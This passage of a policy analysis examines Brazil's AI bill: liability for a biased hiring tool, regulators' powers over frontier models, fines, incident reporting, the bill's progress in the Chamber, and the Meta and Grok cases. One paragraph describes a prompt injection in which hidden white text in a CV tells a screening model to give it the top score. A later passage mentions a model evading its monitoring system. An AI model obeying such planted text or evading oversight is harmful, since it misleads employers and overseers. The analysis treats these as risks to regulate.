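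The candidate bought nothing, so her claim against the chain would not be a consumer claim. She might have a better chance of using the Code against the Recife firm, because the Code protects anyone harmed by a defective product or service, including people who did not buy it. But a court could find that consumer law does not cover a recruitment dispute.

Under the Civil Code, she would normally have to prove fault, unless the defendant's activity by its nature creates a risk to other people's rights. Under Article 36, courts must consider the system's autonomy and level of risk when deciding which liability rules apply. Her lawyer would argue that a use on the high-risk list falls under the exception, but the bill does not settle this.

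Article 37 would help the rejected cashier more. It requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is at a particular disadvantage, or if how the system works makes proof excessively difficult. She could meet both conditions. The chain might then have to prove that the tool did not discriminate against her, or that she would have been rejected anyway. She would presumably still have to show that she applied and was turned down.

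The chain could lose simply because it has no evidence. The Recife firm may hold the logs, and the AI company may have withdrawn the model version used to score her. Article 37 does not specify which defendant bears the burden when another company has the proof. This gives the chain a strong reason to demand records in its contract with the Recife firm, and the firm a reason to demand them from the AI company. A small firm may be unable to get this from a large supplier that offers everyone the same terms.

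Her compensation might be modest. If the chain interviewed ten people for two jobs, an interview would have given her roughly a one-in-five chance of being hired. Brazilian courts can compensate a lost chance, but they value it below the job itself. A collective action, which Article 11 allows, would suit this harm better because it could combine many small losses and provide the larger sample needed to detect bias.

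She also has some protection while the bill is still in Congress. Brazil already regulates personal data, automated decisions and consumer products, according to Legal 500's *Brazil Is Not Waiting for an AI Act*.

### Control over the use and control over the model

There is a good argument for holding the supermarket chain mainly responsible. It chose the cut-off and decided nobody would read the CVs below it. If it had used the scores only to decide which CVs to read first, the same biased model would have done much less harm. The chain could also have stopped using the tool at any time.

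The argument for holding the developers responsible is that the chain can't fix a problem it doesn't know about. Even if it noticed the problem, its options would be crude, such as ignoring the scores of everyone with a career break. The Recife firm could remove dates from CVs before sending them to the model, but this would also hide relevant experience. Only the AI company could change how its model treats career breaks for all its customers at once.

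Some faults need work from both developers. An applicant could hide an instruction in white text on a white page, telling the model to give the CV the highest score, and the supermarket chain would probably never know it was there. The Recife firm can strip out hidden text, and the AI company can train the model to ignore instructions inside documents, but neither measure is completely reliable alone.

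Companies further down the chain can work around many faults in a model but cannot remove them. This is a reason to give each company duties that match its stage in the chain and its knowledge, as the bill does. But the duties work only if information reaches the company that has to act, and the bill protects that flow of information best when a firm buys access through an API. In cases involving direct use of chatbots or unsupported open models, a judge who reverses the burden of proof may be asking for evidence that no company in Brazil has.

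## The Senate text: what regulators could do about frontier models

Suppose the AI company, which is based abroad, is about to release a new frontier model to thousands of customers in Brazil, including banks, hospitals and shops. Its own tests show that the model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. The company has written the documents that Article 30 requires and added filters to comply with Article 31. Whether Brazil could do more depends on which authority is in charge, what it can inspect, and how it can put pressure on a company with few staff in the country.

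### Which authority would be in charge

Article 47 gives the ANPD full power to regulate, supervise and punish in economic activities that have no regulator. No Brazilian agency specifically regulates the training of general-purpose models, so the ANPD would probably supervise the companies that train them. Article 33 supports this reading, because under it the ANPD approves the codes of conduct for general-purpose AI.

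The model's customers, however, have regulators. Article 48 gives each sectoral authority power over the development, implementation and use of AI within its legal field. If the AI company sold a special version of its model to banks, the Central Bank could claim that building it was development in the banking sector. Anvisa could make a similar claim about a version for hospitals. The ANPD could not overrule either, because the bill creates no hierarchy between the authorities.

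The sensible division is for the ANPD to supervise the model and for the other regulators to supervise its use in their own fields. Article 46 lets the ANPD sign agreements with them to settle this division. Article 74 of the December committee text also requires the government to define the role of a federal mediation chamber, which could presumably hear disputes between agencies. Until they sign these agreements, two regulators might give the company conflicting orders, or each might wait for the other to act.

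This arrangement was a compromise. The Senate dropped the idea of a central enforcement authority in mid-2024, according to Zanatta and Rielli, and businesses in many industries had wanted to avoid concentrating power in a new agency. Some senators then tried to remove the ANPD's remaining power. Marcos Rogério's Amendment 153 would have deleted Article 47. Amendments 156 and 160, by Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus, would have deleted both Article 47 and a duplicate of it in Article 46. Gomes kept the power, explaining that it applies only where no sectoral regulator exists. Frontier developers have no such regulator, so deleting the power would have left them without an obvious supervisor.

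The revised text of 19 December from Brazil's National Congress removes the duplicate. It also weakens Article 45 by authorising the executive to establish the SIA, whereas the committee's version established it directly. The change was probably made because, under Brazil's Constitution, only the president may propose laws that create federal bodies. The ANPD already exists and Article 45 names it as the coordinating authority, so it could probably start work without the rest of the system. But a company could argue that the ANPD's powers depend on a system that the president has not yet created.

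### What the ANPD could inspect

Article 31 gives regulators their clearest right to see a developer's records. Any member of the SIA could demand evidence of the measures a developer took to identify, analyse and mitigate risks, but only after opening a specific administrative proceeding. A regulator therefore could not use the article to collect this evidence routinely from every developer.

In the example, the ANPD could ask how the company tested its filters against requests for help with network attacks. The article does not expressly cover the test records or the list of remaining risks that the company keeps under Article 30. The company would probably have to reveal some of this anyway, since it can hardly prove that a filter works without explaining what the model would do unfiltered.

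Article 49 lets the ANPD carry out or order audits only of high-risk systems and of systems that produce "relevant legal effects". It does not list systemic risk as a ground for an audit. The bill defines relevant legal effects as negative legal consequences that change, block or end something and affect fundamental rights and freedoms. A program that cuts off someone's benefits has such an effect. A model that helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers can do far more damage, but the audit clause would probably not cover it because it does not change anyone's legal position.

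The ANPD's best argument is that "full" supervisory power under Article 47 must include the power to inspect. The company could reply that a Brazilian public body may do only what the law authorises, and that Congress chose two categories for audits and left out a third. A court would probably let the ANPD demand documents under Article 47, but it is less certain that it would let the agency send in testers.

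Regulators could also audit a high-risk product that contains the model, such as the Recife firm's recruitment tool. The auditors could examine how the model treats job applicants, but they would have little reason to test whether it can break into networks.

The ANPD could also use Article 12 to order a full algorithmic impact assessment, after hearing the company's defence. The company would have to analyse the danger in writing, but it would still be assessing its own model.

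Article 15 lists harm to cybersecurity among the criteria for adding high-risk uses. Regulators could therefore add "finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer networks" to the high-risk list, after the long procedure in Article 16. But read literally, Article 14 would make the model high-risk only when somebody used it that way, and by then the attack might have started.

The Chamber could fix all this by adding systemic risk to the audit clause. Specifying what access auditors get would also help. Testing the same filtered chatbot the public uses shows how well the filters work, but auditors need an unfiltered version to learn what the model could provide to someone who stole it or bypassed its filters.

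### A danger that is not on the list of uses

The AI company might run a test of this second kind on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Suppose the model, with its safeguards off, takes over the network without human help in every run.

If nobody is defending the simulated network, the result does not prove that the model could break into a well-defended bank. It would still be a warning that criminals might use the model against targets with weaker security, such as a small hospital.

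None of the twelve uses in Article 14 covers this ability. The item on critical infrastructure covers AI that works as a safety device, for example in a water or electricity network. It does not cover AI that someone uses to attack the network from outside.

This seems to fall within the definition of systemic risk, which extends to the rights to life and health. Stolen customer records would also affect privacy, and even a purely financial loss could count, because the Constitution protects property as a fundamental right.

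More seriously, the definition does not require developers to look for this danger. A company thinking about fundamental rights might test its model for discrimination and leaks of personal data but never test it on a cyber range. Article 30 would then require the company to document the tests it did. The ANPD could reduce this problem by issuing guidance listing the abilities that assessments should cover, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

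### What the bill lacks before release

An AI company would not have to notify the ANPD before releasing a new model. The agency might learn about it from the news on launch day, after Brazilian firms had started building on it. Even two weeks' notice would let officials ask for the test results and decide whether to object.

The bill also doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the model. Article 34 lets regulators accredit independent bodies to check whether firms follow the required governance measures. That could become a basis for outside testing, but checking a company's procedures is different from testing what its model can do. Article 49 lets the ANPD accredit institutions to access data for audits and research, but it doesn't mention access to models.

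The bill also sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. Some developers set such levels for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for the most dangerous abilities. Under the Brazilian bill, a company that found such an ability in its model would have to document it and take measures against it, but the bill does not specify when the remaining risk is too great for a release. However, the tests behind fixed limits can go out of date within months. A workable compromise would be for the law to require limits and for the ANPD to set and revise them.

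The last gap concerns the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards, so the filters that Article 31 requires would no longer help. Article 17, which is one sentence long, requires firms to keep their AI systems secure and leaves the details to regulation, so the ANPD could use it to write rules on protecting weights.

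### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Even a good rule on weights might not apply when it is needed most, because Article 1 excludes AI used in research, testing and development before it goes on the market or into service. A thief could steal a model months before its release.

Laws on consumers, personal data, the environment and copyright still apply despite the exclusion, and tests in real conditions must comply with the bill. If the company tested on live websites whether an unreleased model could book flights, the bill would probably apply, but the same test on copies of those websites would be exempt.

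A model that a company uses for its own work and never sells is harder to classify. If employees use it to answer letters from customers, the company has probably put it into service. If they use it to write code and run experiments for the next model, the company could say that this is development, which is exempt. The second use may be riskier, because the model could introduce unnoticed faults into its successor. Yet Articles 30 and 31 would apply to neither use, since they cover only models that a developer is about to make available commercially.

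There are good reasons for the exclusion. A university student should not need a lawyer to train an experimental model, and nobody can properly assess a system before it is built and tested. A narrower exclusion could still exempt ordinary research while requiring developers of the most capable models to protect their weights and report serious incidents. The immediate effect for Brazil would be small, because most frontier developers work abroad and the bill has no clause that clearly extends it to their internal work.

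### Orders and penalties

If the ANPD learned about the danger in time, its strongest tool would be a preventive measure under Article 50. It can impose one before or during a proceeding when it has evidence or a well-founded fear that a company may cause irreparable or hard-to-repair harm. The article names no specific measures except a fine to enforce an order. The ANPD could perhaps require the company to delay the Brazilian launch, or to switch off the model's ability to run programs by itself until the filters improve.

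Gomes rejected Amendment 173, from de Jesus, which would have given this power to "the competent sectoral authority". For a model used in every sector, the change would have caused a dispute over which authority was competent just when one of them needed to act.

After a proceeding, the penalties range from a warning to a permanent ban. The ANPD can:

- fine the company or publicise the violation;
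- bar it for up to five years from regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules;
- suspend the development, supply or operation of the system, wholly or in part;
- prohibit the company from processing particular databases.

For AI in the banned category, a company would face at least a fine and a suspension of its activities. In other cases, the regulator would have to consider twelve factors, including good faith, the damage and how quickly the company corrected the problem. The regulator would also have to publish its method for calculating penalties, after a public consultation.

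#### How large the fine could be

The committee's text limits a fine to R$50 million per infraction, "or" up to 2% of the group's gross revenue in Brazil in the previous year, excluding taxes. The Portuguese sentence is ungrammatical and can be read in at least three ways. The table shows the maximum fine for one infraction under each reading.

| Reading | Revenue of R$1 billion | Revenue of R$10 billion |
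|---|---|---|
| R$50 million is the ceiling, and 2% is a further limit for companies | R$20 million | R$50 million |
| For companies, 2% replaces the R$50 million | R$20 million | R$200 million |
| The higher of the two limits applies | R$50 million | R$200 million |

The two limits are equal at a revenue of R$2.5 billion. Above that, under the first reading, the maximum fine falls as a share of revenue as the company's revenue grows. At R$10 billion, it is 0.5%.

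The revised text of 19 December drops the word "or", at least in the English translation. *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial é apresentado no Senado Federal* (Palhares and Villela, 2023) reports that the 2023 bill also gave both figures without "or", so the clause is roughly back to its original form. The deletion weakens the third reading but does not settle the choice between the other two. The words "limited, in total" support the first, as does Brazil's data protection law, which uses the same figures and clearly makes R$50 million the maximum. Courts also tend to read penalties narrowly, so a large developer can probably expect a limit of R$50 million unless the Chamber rewrites the clause.

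The limit applies "per infraction", but the bill does not define how to count infractions. If a company leaves out three of the seven items in Article 30, that could be one infraction or three, so the maximum might be R$50 million or R$150 million.

The company might also be fined twice for the same conduct. If it trained a model on unlawfully collected personal data, the ANPD could fine it under both the AI law and the data protection law. Senator Esperidião Amin proposed ruling out such double penalties under data protection and consumer law, and Amendment 173 would have barred a second administrative penalty for the same act more generally. The Senate adopted neither, and according to its records, senators rejected or withdrew every amendment proposed for the final vote. Under the bill, an earlier penalty is only one of the twelve factors.

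The R$50 million limit also applies to the fine that enforces preventive orders. If the ANPD charged R$1 million for each day the company ignored an order, the fine would stop growing after 50 days. A company that expected to earn more than R$50 million from the launch could decide to pay, so suspension is a more serious threat to a large developer than any fine.

#### Eighteen months without penalties

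None of these measures would be available at first, because the committee's timetable starts Article 50 550 days after the duties for general-purpose and generative AI. During that period, the ANPD could demand evidence and write rules, but it could not fine a developer for breaking them or impose preventive measures, which are in the same article. If a dangerous model came out in the first year, regulators would have to rely on consumer or data protection law, or ask a court to act.

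A grace period for fines is reasonable while companies learn new rules, but it makes much less sense for emergency orders, which exist to prevent irreversible harm. The Chamber could make the second paragraph of Article 50 take effect earlier and keep the current start date for fines.

### Reports of serious incidents

Article 42 requires AI firms to report serious security incidents, including risks to people's lives, interruptions to critical infrastructure and serious violations of fundamental rights. The report goes to the sectoral authority, which checks how serious the incident is and can order the firm to limit or reverse the damage.

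This works well when the incident and the firm belong to one sector. But suppose criminals use the AI company's model to black out a city, and the company discovers this from its logs. It could report the attack to Aneel, the electricity regulator, or to the ANPD, which supervises the company. If it told only Aneel, the ANPD might not hear that a model used across the country had helped with an attack. The bill requires regulators to send the competition authority any information that may be relevant to competition law, but it has no similar rule about sending incident reports to the ANPD.

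The duty also depends on each authority first setting a deadline and defining what counts as serious, so a slow authority would delay reporting for its whole sector. Article 46 offers a solution to both problems by letting the ANPD, with the other members of the SIA, make binding rules on how firms report. These rules could create one form that goes to the ANPD and the relevant sectoral authority at the same time.

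Regulators might never learn of a near miss, because a company that found its model had got around the monitoring system during a routine task without causing harm could decide that this was not a serious incident. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because small failures often come before large ones, and the ANPD could do the same. Article 46 also lets the ANPD receive anonymous complaints and keep the informant's identity confidential, so an employee who disagreed with the company's decision could contact the regulator directly.

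### Enforcing the rules against a foreign company

Brazil's main advantage is its market of more than 200 million people, which a leading AI company would be reluctant to give up. Many such companies also have Brazilian customers, contracts and bank accounts, which courts can reach.

Brazil's Supreme Court used this power in August 2024, when it ordered internet providers to block the foreign-owned social network X, which had closed its Brazilian office and defied court orders. The court lifted the block in October, after X appointed a legal representative and paid its fines. A company that sells a chatbot or an API could face the same kind of order.

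However, blocking an AI model could do more damage to Brazilian businesses. If the ANPD suspended the AI company's API, the Recife firm's tool would stop working the same day, and so might a hospital's record system. Regulators would hesitate to cause that harm, and the company would know it. The ANPD could more credibly threaten a partial suspension, which would stop the company from signing up new customers or block only the functions that made the model dangerous.

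Penalties in Brazil would have little effect on some developers. One that publishes an open model and earns nothing in the country could owe nothing on two of the three readings of the fine clause, because the 2% would be calculated on its earnings there. Blocking its website would not remove copies already downloaded. If a developer has no assets in Brazil, the ANPD would need help from foreign courts, which seldom enforce another state's administrative fines.

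The bill could make enforcement easier by requiring foreign developers to appoint a representative in Brazil. Without one, officials may spend weeks trying to deliver a notice. The bill also does not define its territorial reach. Article 2 refers to the development, implementation and use of AI "in Brazil", which should cover a foreign model that Brazilians use, but an explicit clause would prevent disputes over this.

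The ANPD's capacity is more in doubt than its legal powers. On top of its existing data protection work, the bill would require it to write general rules, run the database of high-risk systems, provide the software for marking synthetic content, approve codes and coordinate the other authorities. Article 74 promises the resources but sets no budget or number of staff.

Data protection expertise would help the ANPD judge whether training data was lawful, but it would help much less with a report on a simulated network attack. For that, the agency would need people who can tell whether the test was realistic, whether it showed the model's full abilities, and whether a determined user could get around a proposed filter. Such people are scarce, and AI companies can pay them much more than a government can.

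Computing costs are probably a smaller obstacle. The expensive parts are building a realistic network and employing people who understand the results. The ANPD would also need the developer to provide a model without safeguards, which the bill does not clearly require.

### Whether Brazil should rely on foreign tests

Brazil has good reason to let countries with more expertise do the testing, because few frontier developers are based there. A model's ability to break into a network is much the same in London and in São Paulo. If forty governments each demanded a version of the model without safeguards, they would repeat one another's work and create more opportunities for someone to steal it. Brazil could instead spend its limited money on protecting hospitals and power companies. The bill already leaves room for relying on foreign tests, since Article 34 allows agreements to recognise conformity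 assessments from abroad and Article 49 requires the ANPD to cooperate with foreign authorities.

Using foreign institutes' test results would make Brazil dependent on other governments' priorities. A foreign institute chooses which models to test and what to publish, and it could stop sharing results after a change of government or a trade dispute. It is also unlikely to check whether a model writes convincing scams about Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, or whether its safeguards fail more often in Brazilian Portuguese. Someone in Brazil would still have to interpret the results. For example, a test on a network without defenders could not show how well a Brazilian hospital with one overworked technician would cope with an attack.

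It would be better for the ANPD to accept foreign tests for dangers that are the same everywhere, and have its own staff work with Brazilian universities on tests related to scams, elections and public services. It should also require developers to hand over any results they already have from foreign institutes before releasing a model in Brazil. This would cost the companies almost nothing, and a small team could read the reports. The ANPD might be able to demand them under Article 47, but an explicit duty in Article 30 would be safer, because a company could otherwise dispute the request for months while the model was on sale.

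## 2025 and 2026: the bill in the Chamber and the rules already in force

The Chamber of Deputies received the bill in March 2025 and has not yet voted on it. *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (Leitão, 2026) reports that the bill was still stalled on 23 November 2026. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, appears not to have published a draft, so there is no Chamber version of Articles 29 to 33 to compare with the Senate's. Meanwhile, Brazilian authorities have used other laws against Meta's AI training and sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot on X.

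### The special committee and its hearings

The Chamber set up a special committee for the bill, chaired by Luísa Canziani. The committee's timetable, Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), scheduled hearings from June to September 2025 and set a 25 November deadline for Ribeiro's report. The hearings finished on time, but the report missed its deadline. On 24 November the committee was still holding a seminar in Fortaleza, which Carneiro and Fernandes summarised for committee members in *Informação Técnica*.

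*Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Nóvoa and Mendonça, 2025) breaks down the speakers at the hearings by sector. About 33% of the outside speakers came from the private sector, 28% from government, 22% from civil society and 15% from the technical and scientific community. The balance varied a lot between hearings. At the hearing on national competitiveness, two-thirds of the speakers came from companies. No civil-society group spoke there or at the next two hearings, on infrastructure and regulatory sandboxes.

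The main topics of the hearings included data centres, fundamental rights, copyright and digital sovereignty. A hearing on 2 September covered generative AI and copyright together. Rodrigues and colleagues do not list cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over AI among the dominant topics. Ribeiro would therefore have to look elsewhere for advice on whether the bill's definition of systemic risk deals properly with these dangers.

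### Models or finished systems

The hearings left open whether Brazil should regulate foundation models, which are roughly what the bill calls general-purpose models, or the systems that companies build with them. Rodrigues and colleagues also record a comparison between an engine and a car that applies to this question. A manufacturer can put the same engine in an ambulance or a delivery van, and the safety of either depends on its brakes, tyres and driver, which is a reason to inspect the finished vehicle.

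But engine makers have duties too, because a faulty engine affects every vehicle built around it and the carmaker may be unable to repair it. A language model also needs much less added to it than an engine does before someone can use it. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open model and ask it to write scam messages.

If the Chamber regulated only systems, the AI company would still have duties for its own chatbot, but might not have any for the model it rents to the Recife firm. The firm could lose its right to documentation and instructions, and a developer that published only a trained model could escape the section entirely. If the Chamber regulated only models, the section would not cover the Recife firm's office assistant. That would spare a small company an assessment when it lacks most of the information needed to do it. Regulating only models seems better, as long as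 developers cannot avoid their duties by selling a model only inside a finished product.

### Other requests and the replies to them

Another proposal from the hearings combined technological neutrality with a safe harbour. A neutral law avoids special rules for one technology, partly because such rules become outdated quickly. Strict neutrality would be hard to reconcile with a section written for general-purpose and generative AI. Supporters of the section could reply that the Senate's definitions depend mostly on what a model can do or produce, so they could still apply if developers changed their methods.

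A safe harbour would go further than the Senate's rule on codes of practice, because it would protect a company from penalties if it followed an agreed standard. The company that makes jingles could work through a checklist and know that it had done enough. But a developer could follow the checklist while knowing about a serious fault that the checklist doesn't mention, so the protection should end when the developer knows of such a fault and does nothing about it.

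Businesses often complain about a lack of predictability. Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) warned that a law meant to give companies certainty could leave them less certain if the Chamber left the text unchanged. The complaint has some merit because the definition of systemic risk is vague. But deleting the section would not give developers certainty either, because regulators would still apply broad data and consumer laws, often after a product's launch.

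The industry federation of Minas Gerais, FIEMG (2025), was more positive about parts of the bill and praised its emphasis on human supervision. Its study also refers to "systemic risks" from intentional or unintentional uses, a phrase from the 2023 bill, so FIEMG may have based at least some of its comments on the older text. The 2023 bill did not contain Articles 29 to 33, so the study may not be good evidence of what industry thinks of them.

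Direitos na Rede asked the Chamber to delete the words "with the purpose of" from the first ban in Article 13, which covers AI that leads people to harm themselves or others, because intention is hard to prove. But a general chatbot with millions of users will occasionally have a harmful effect on someone, and without any test of purpose, a strict reading could ban the chatbot itself. The law could avoid both problems by banning a system only if its developers know that it often causes this harm and leave it unchanged.

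Data Privacy Brasil's proposed right to object to AI training would be hard to apply once a model is finished, because a developer cannot easily remove one person's data from it. The developer can exclude the data before training, as Meta agreed to do in Brazil in 2024. The right would therefore work best if companies had to tell people about it well before training started.

The hearings left open whether developers should pay for training on copyrighted works or for using the resulting model commercially. Payment for training is easier to connect to particular works, but a company could train its model abroad and argue that Brazilian law did not apply. Payment for commercial use would cover every model sold in Brazil, but someone would have to work out each work's share of the revenue.

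Speakers also discussed letting copyright holders opt out through robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which parts of a website to avoid. This method is cheap and developers can follow it automatically, but only the website's owner controls the file, so a songwriter couldn't use it to opt out lyrics posted on someone else's site. In August 2026, experts and government representatives were still calling for rules that protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

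### The postponement of June 2026

A vote seemed close in early June 2026. AI was on the agenda in Congress for the week of 7 June, according to Sobreira (2026), in *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda*. On 9 June, Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ruled out a vote that week. Lins reports three reasons: Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the agenda, and the Chamber was still talking to the Senate. (The president can mark a bill as urgent, and if deputies do not vote on it within 45 days, it holds up most other votes.)

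By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reports that on 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached. The Chamber attaches bills on similar subjects so that deputies can consider them together, and Ribeiro could take provisions from any of the attached proposals.

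Ribeiro's public statements give only a few hints about his text. He ruled out using the bill to create incentives for data centres and asked Congress to prioritise a separate bill on them (Sobreira, 2026, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*). He also called for a "living law" on AI at a forum in Lisbon (PB Agora, 2026, *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA*). The phrase suggests a law that regulators can update without waiting for Congress.

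Leaving details to regulators could improve the rules for general-purpose AI or remove developers' duties. A law could require developers to assess systemic risk and let the ANPD revise the list of tests every year. It could instead say only that regulators may issue rules on general-purpose AI, and developers would then have no duties until regulators wrote those rules. Leitão claims that large technology companies want to delay the vote for as long as possible, then strip the bill of its substance and leave its main subjects to later regulation.

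Leitão's evidence mostly concerns another bill, on competition in digital markets. Trade associations sent letters to deputies' offices asking them not to vote on it, and the deputy Nikolas Ferreira celebrated when it came off the agenda. The column describes no similar episode for the AI bill, and there was a simpler reason for that bill's delay in June, when the deputies had no finished report to vote on. The companies' allies also cannot block everything, as the Chamber later finished voting on the competition bill, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*.

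Little time remains in this Congress. The legislative year ends on 22 December, and the deputies elected in October take office on 1 February 2027. The AI bill would remain pending, because the Chamber's rules exempt Senate bills from archiving. But the special committee ends with the current legislature, so the new Chamber would have to set up another committee or take the bill straight to the floor, possibly with a different rapporteur.

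### If the Chamber changes the text

If the Chamber approved the Senate's text unchanged, it would go to the president, who has fifteen working days to sign or veto it. If the Chamber rejected the bill, Congress would archive it. If the Chamber changed it, the bill would return to the Senate for a final vote on the changes.

At that stage senators can accept or reject the Chamber's changes, but they cannot write a third version. If the Chamber deleted Article 31, the Senate could restore it by rejecting the deletion, but could not limit it to systems with systemic risk. The Senate can also vote on parts of a new text separately, which could create inconsistencies. If the Chamber defined systemic risk by computing power in Article 4 and rewrote Article 30 to match, senators might accept only the new Article 30, which would then refer to a threshold that the law didn't contain.

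An agreement between the two houses before the Chamber votes would reduce this risk. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* also reports that Motta made the vote conditional on alignment with the Senate. But the houses may settle the difficult points privately, after the committee published its hearings in full for a year.

The Chamber can correct drafting errors in the Senate's text without returning the bill to the Senate if the correction does not alter the meaning, as with fixing the cross-reference in Article 29. Changing "general-purpose and generative" to "general-purpose or generative" would probably require the bill to return, because it could bring more developers under Article 30. The president could not make that change, because a partial veto must remove a whole article, paragraph or item. A veto could strike out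 Article 31, for example, but could not add or delete a few words.

Jornal Empresas e Negócios reports that the executive has also proposed a companion bill to create the SIA, the national system of AI regulators. This should answer the objection that only the president may propose new federal bodies. But Congress needs to keep the two bills consistent. If it passed only the companion bill, the regulators would have a system for coordinating their work but could not enforce Article 30.

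### Smaller bills that could pass first

The Chamber's science and technology committee has approved narrower bills while the main AI bill is pending. One would give consumers of AI services rights to transparency, human review of automated decisions and deletion of their data, and would require audits against discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Brazil's data protection law already lets people request a review of fully automated decisions, but it doesn't require a person to do the review. The new bill would add that requirement for a bank's customers, but it might not help someone rejected for a cashier's job, who isn't a consumer.

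The committee also approved PL 6706/25, which would apply data protection rules to data used by AI systems, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. The bill would mostly confirm the current position, since the ANPD has already applied those rules to AI training.

Several small laws would be quicker to pass than one large one, and each could deal with a problem that deputies understand well. But a company might then face three definitions of an AI system and three audit rules. Neither of these bills, as described, would require a developer to look for dangers in a general-purpose model before releasing it.

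### What Brazil can already do

Four sets of rules matter most for generative models:

| Rules in force | When they apply to a generative model | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | The developer uses personal data, or the model produces content about an identifiable person | Dangers that do not involve personal data |
| Consumer Defence Code | People use the model as consumers, or a defective service harms them | No routine duty to give regulators test results before release |
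| Digital child-protection law | Children are the intended or likely users | Harm to adults |
| Election rules | The model produces or spreads campaign content | Harm unrelated to elections |

Article 10 of the Consumer Defence Code forbids companies to sell a product or service that they know, or should know, is highly dangerous to health or safety. A company that discovers the danger after release must immediately tell the authorities and consumers. The AI bill has no comparable general ban on releasing a dangerous model. But officials would need evidence to use Article 10 against a frontier model, and the company would hold most of that evidence.

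The digital child-protection law, known as ECA Digital, took effect in March 2026. It covers online services that children are likely to use, even those not designed for children, so it should cover the leading chatbots. Companies must build in protection against harms such as sexual exploitation, and the ANPD supervises them. Foreign companies it covers must also have a legal representative in Brazil, which partly fills a gap in the AI bill. The law probably would not cover a company that sells a model only to banks through an API.

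In August 2025, before the new law, the Attorney General's Office (AGU) gave Meta 72 hours to remove chatbots that posed as children and held sexual conversations. Users had made them with Meta's own tool. The notice could deal with chatbots that officials knew about, but a duty on the tool's developer would better prevent people from making new ones.

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court writes rules for each election, so it can respond to new technology faster than Congress. Since 2024 it has banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate and required labels on other AI-made campaign material. For the 2026 elections it also barred AI providers from letting chatbots recommend candidates, even when a voter asks. Startupi describes the court's demands on companies as immediate and severe.

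The chatbot rule shows that a regulator can place a duty on a model's provider without classifying the model. The provider only has to control one kind of answer. This works because the court can describe that answer fairly precisely. A similar rule would be much harder to write for a danger that nobody has found yet, which is why Article 29 requires developers to search for risks.

#### Meta's training data

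In June 2024 Meta introduced a privacy policy that let it train generative AI on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data for this training and set a fine of R$50,000 for each day it failed to comply. The agency doubted that Meta had a valid legal basis for the training. It also objected that Meta gave users too little information and made opting out too difficult, and that the data included posts by and about children.

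Meta switched off some of its generative AI features in Brazil later that month. On 30 August the ANPD lifted the order after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and make it available to people without accounts. Meta also agreed not to train on the data of users under 18 until the agency reached a final decision.

The ANPD changed a large foreign company's plans within two months, without an AI law. The fine it threatened would have totaled only about R$18 million over a full year, and bad publicity and the prospect of further measures probably mattered more. The case is good evidence that Brazil can enforce rules on training data, the subject of one of Article 30's seven requirements, but weak evidence about the other six, because the order concerned the data used to train the model. If Meta had trained the same model lawfully, the ANPD would have had no reason in this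 case to ask whether the model helped fraudsters.

#### Grok's images

Around the start of 2026, users of X used Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. In January the ANPD, federal prosecutors and the national consumer secretariat, Senacon, jointly recommended that X prevent this. In February they concluded that X's response was insufficient and ordered it to act.

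This case came much closer to regulating a model's behaviour. The authorities wanted the company to change what Grok would produce and to remove images users had already posted. They could demand this partly because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and partly because consumer and child-protection rules applied. X had appointed a representative in Brazil in 2024 to end the block on its service, so officials also had a local contact for their demands.

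Still, officials acted only after people had suffered harm, and several weeks passed between the recommendation and the orders. Article 31 would have required the developer to address this risk before release, though it would not have guaranteed a good filter. Once officials opened a proceeding, X would have had to explain what it had tested and why it had released a tool that ordinary users could so easily misuse.

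The legal grounds were unusually strong because Grok had altered photographs of real people. If a model instead helped someone break into a hospital's network, there might be no altered photograph, child victim or consumer complaint until the attack had succeeded. Prosecutors could charge the attacker under criminal law, but the ANPD would have much weaker grounds to act against the developer before the attack.
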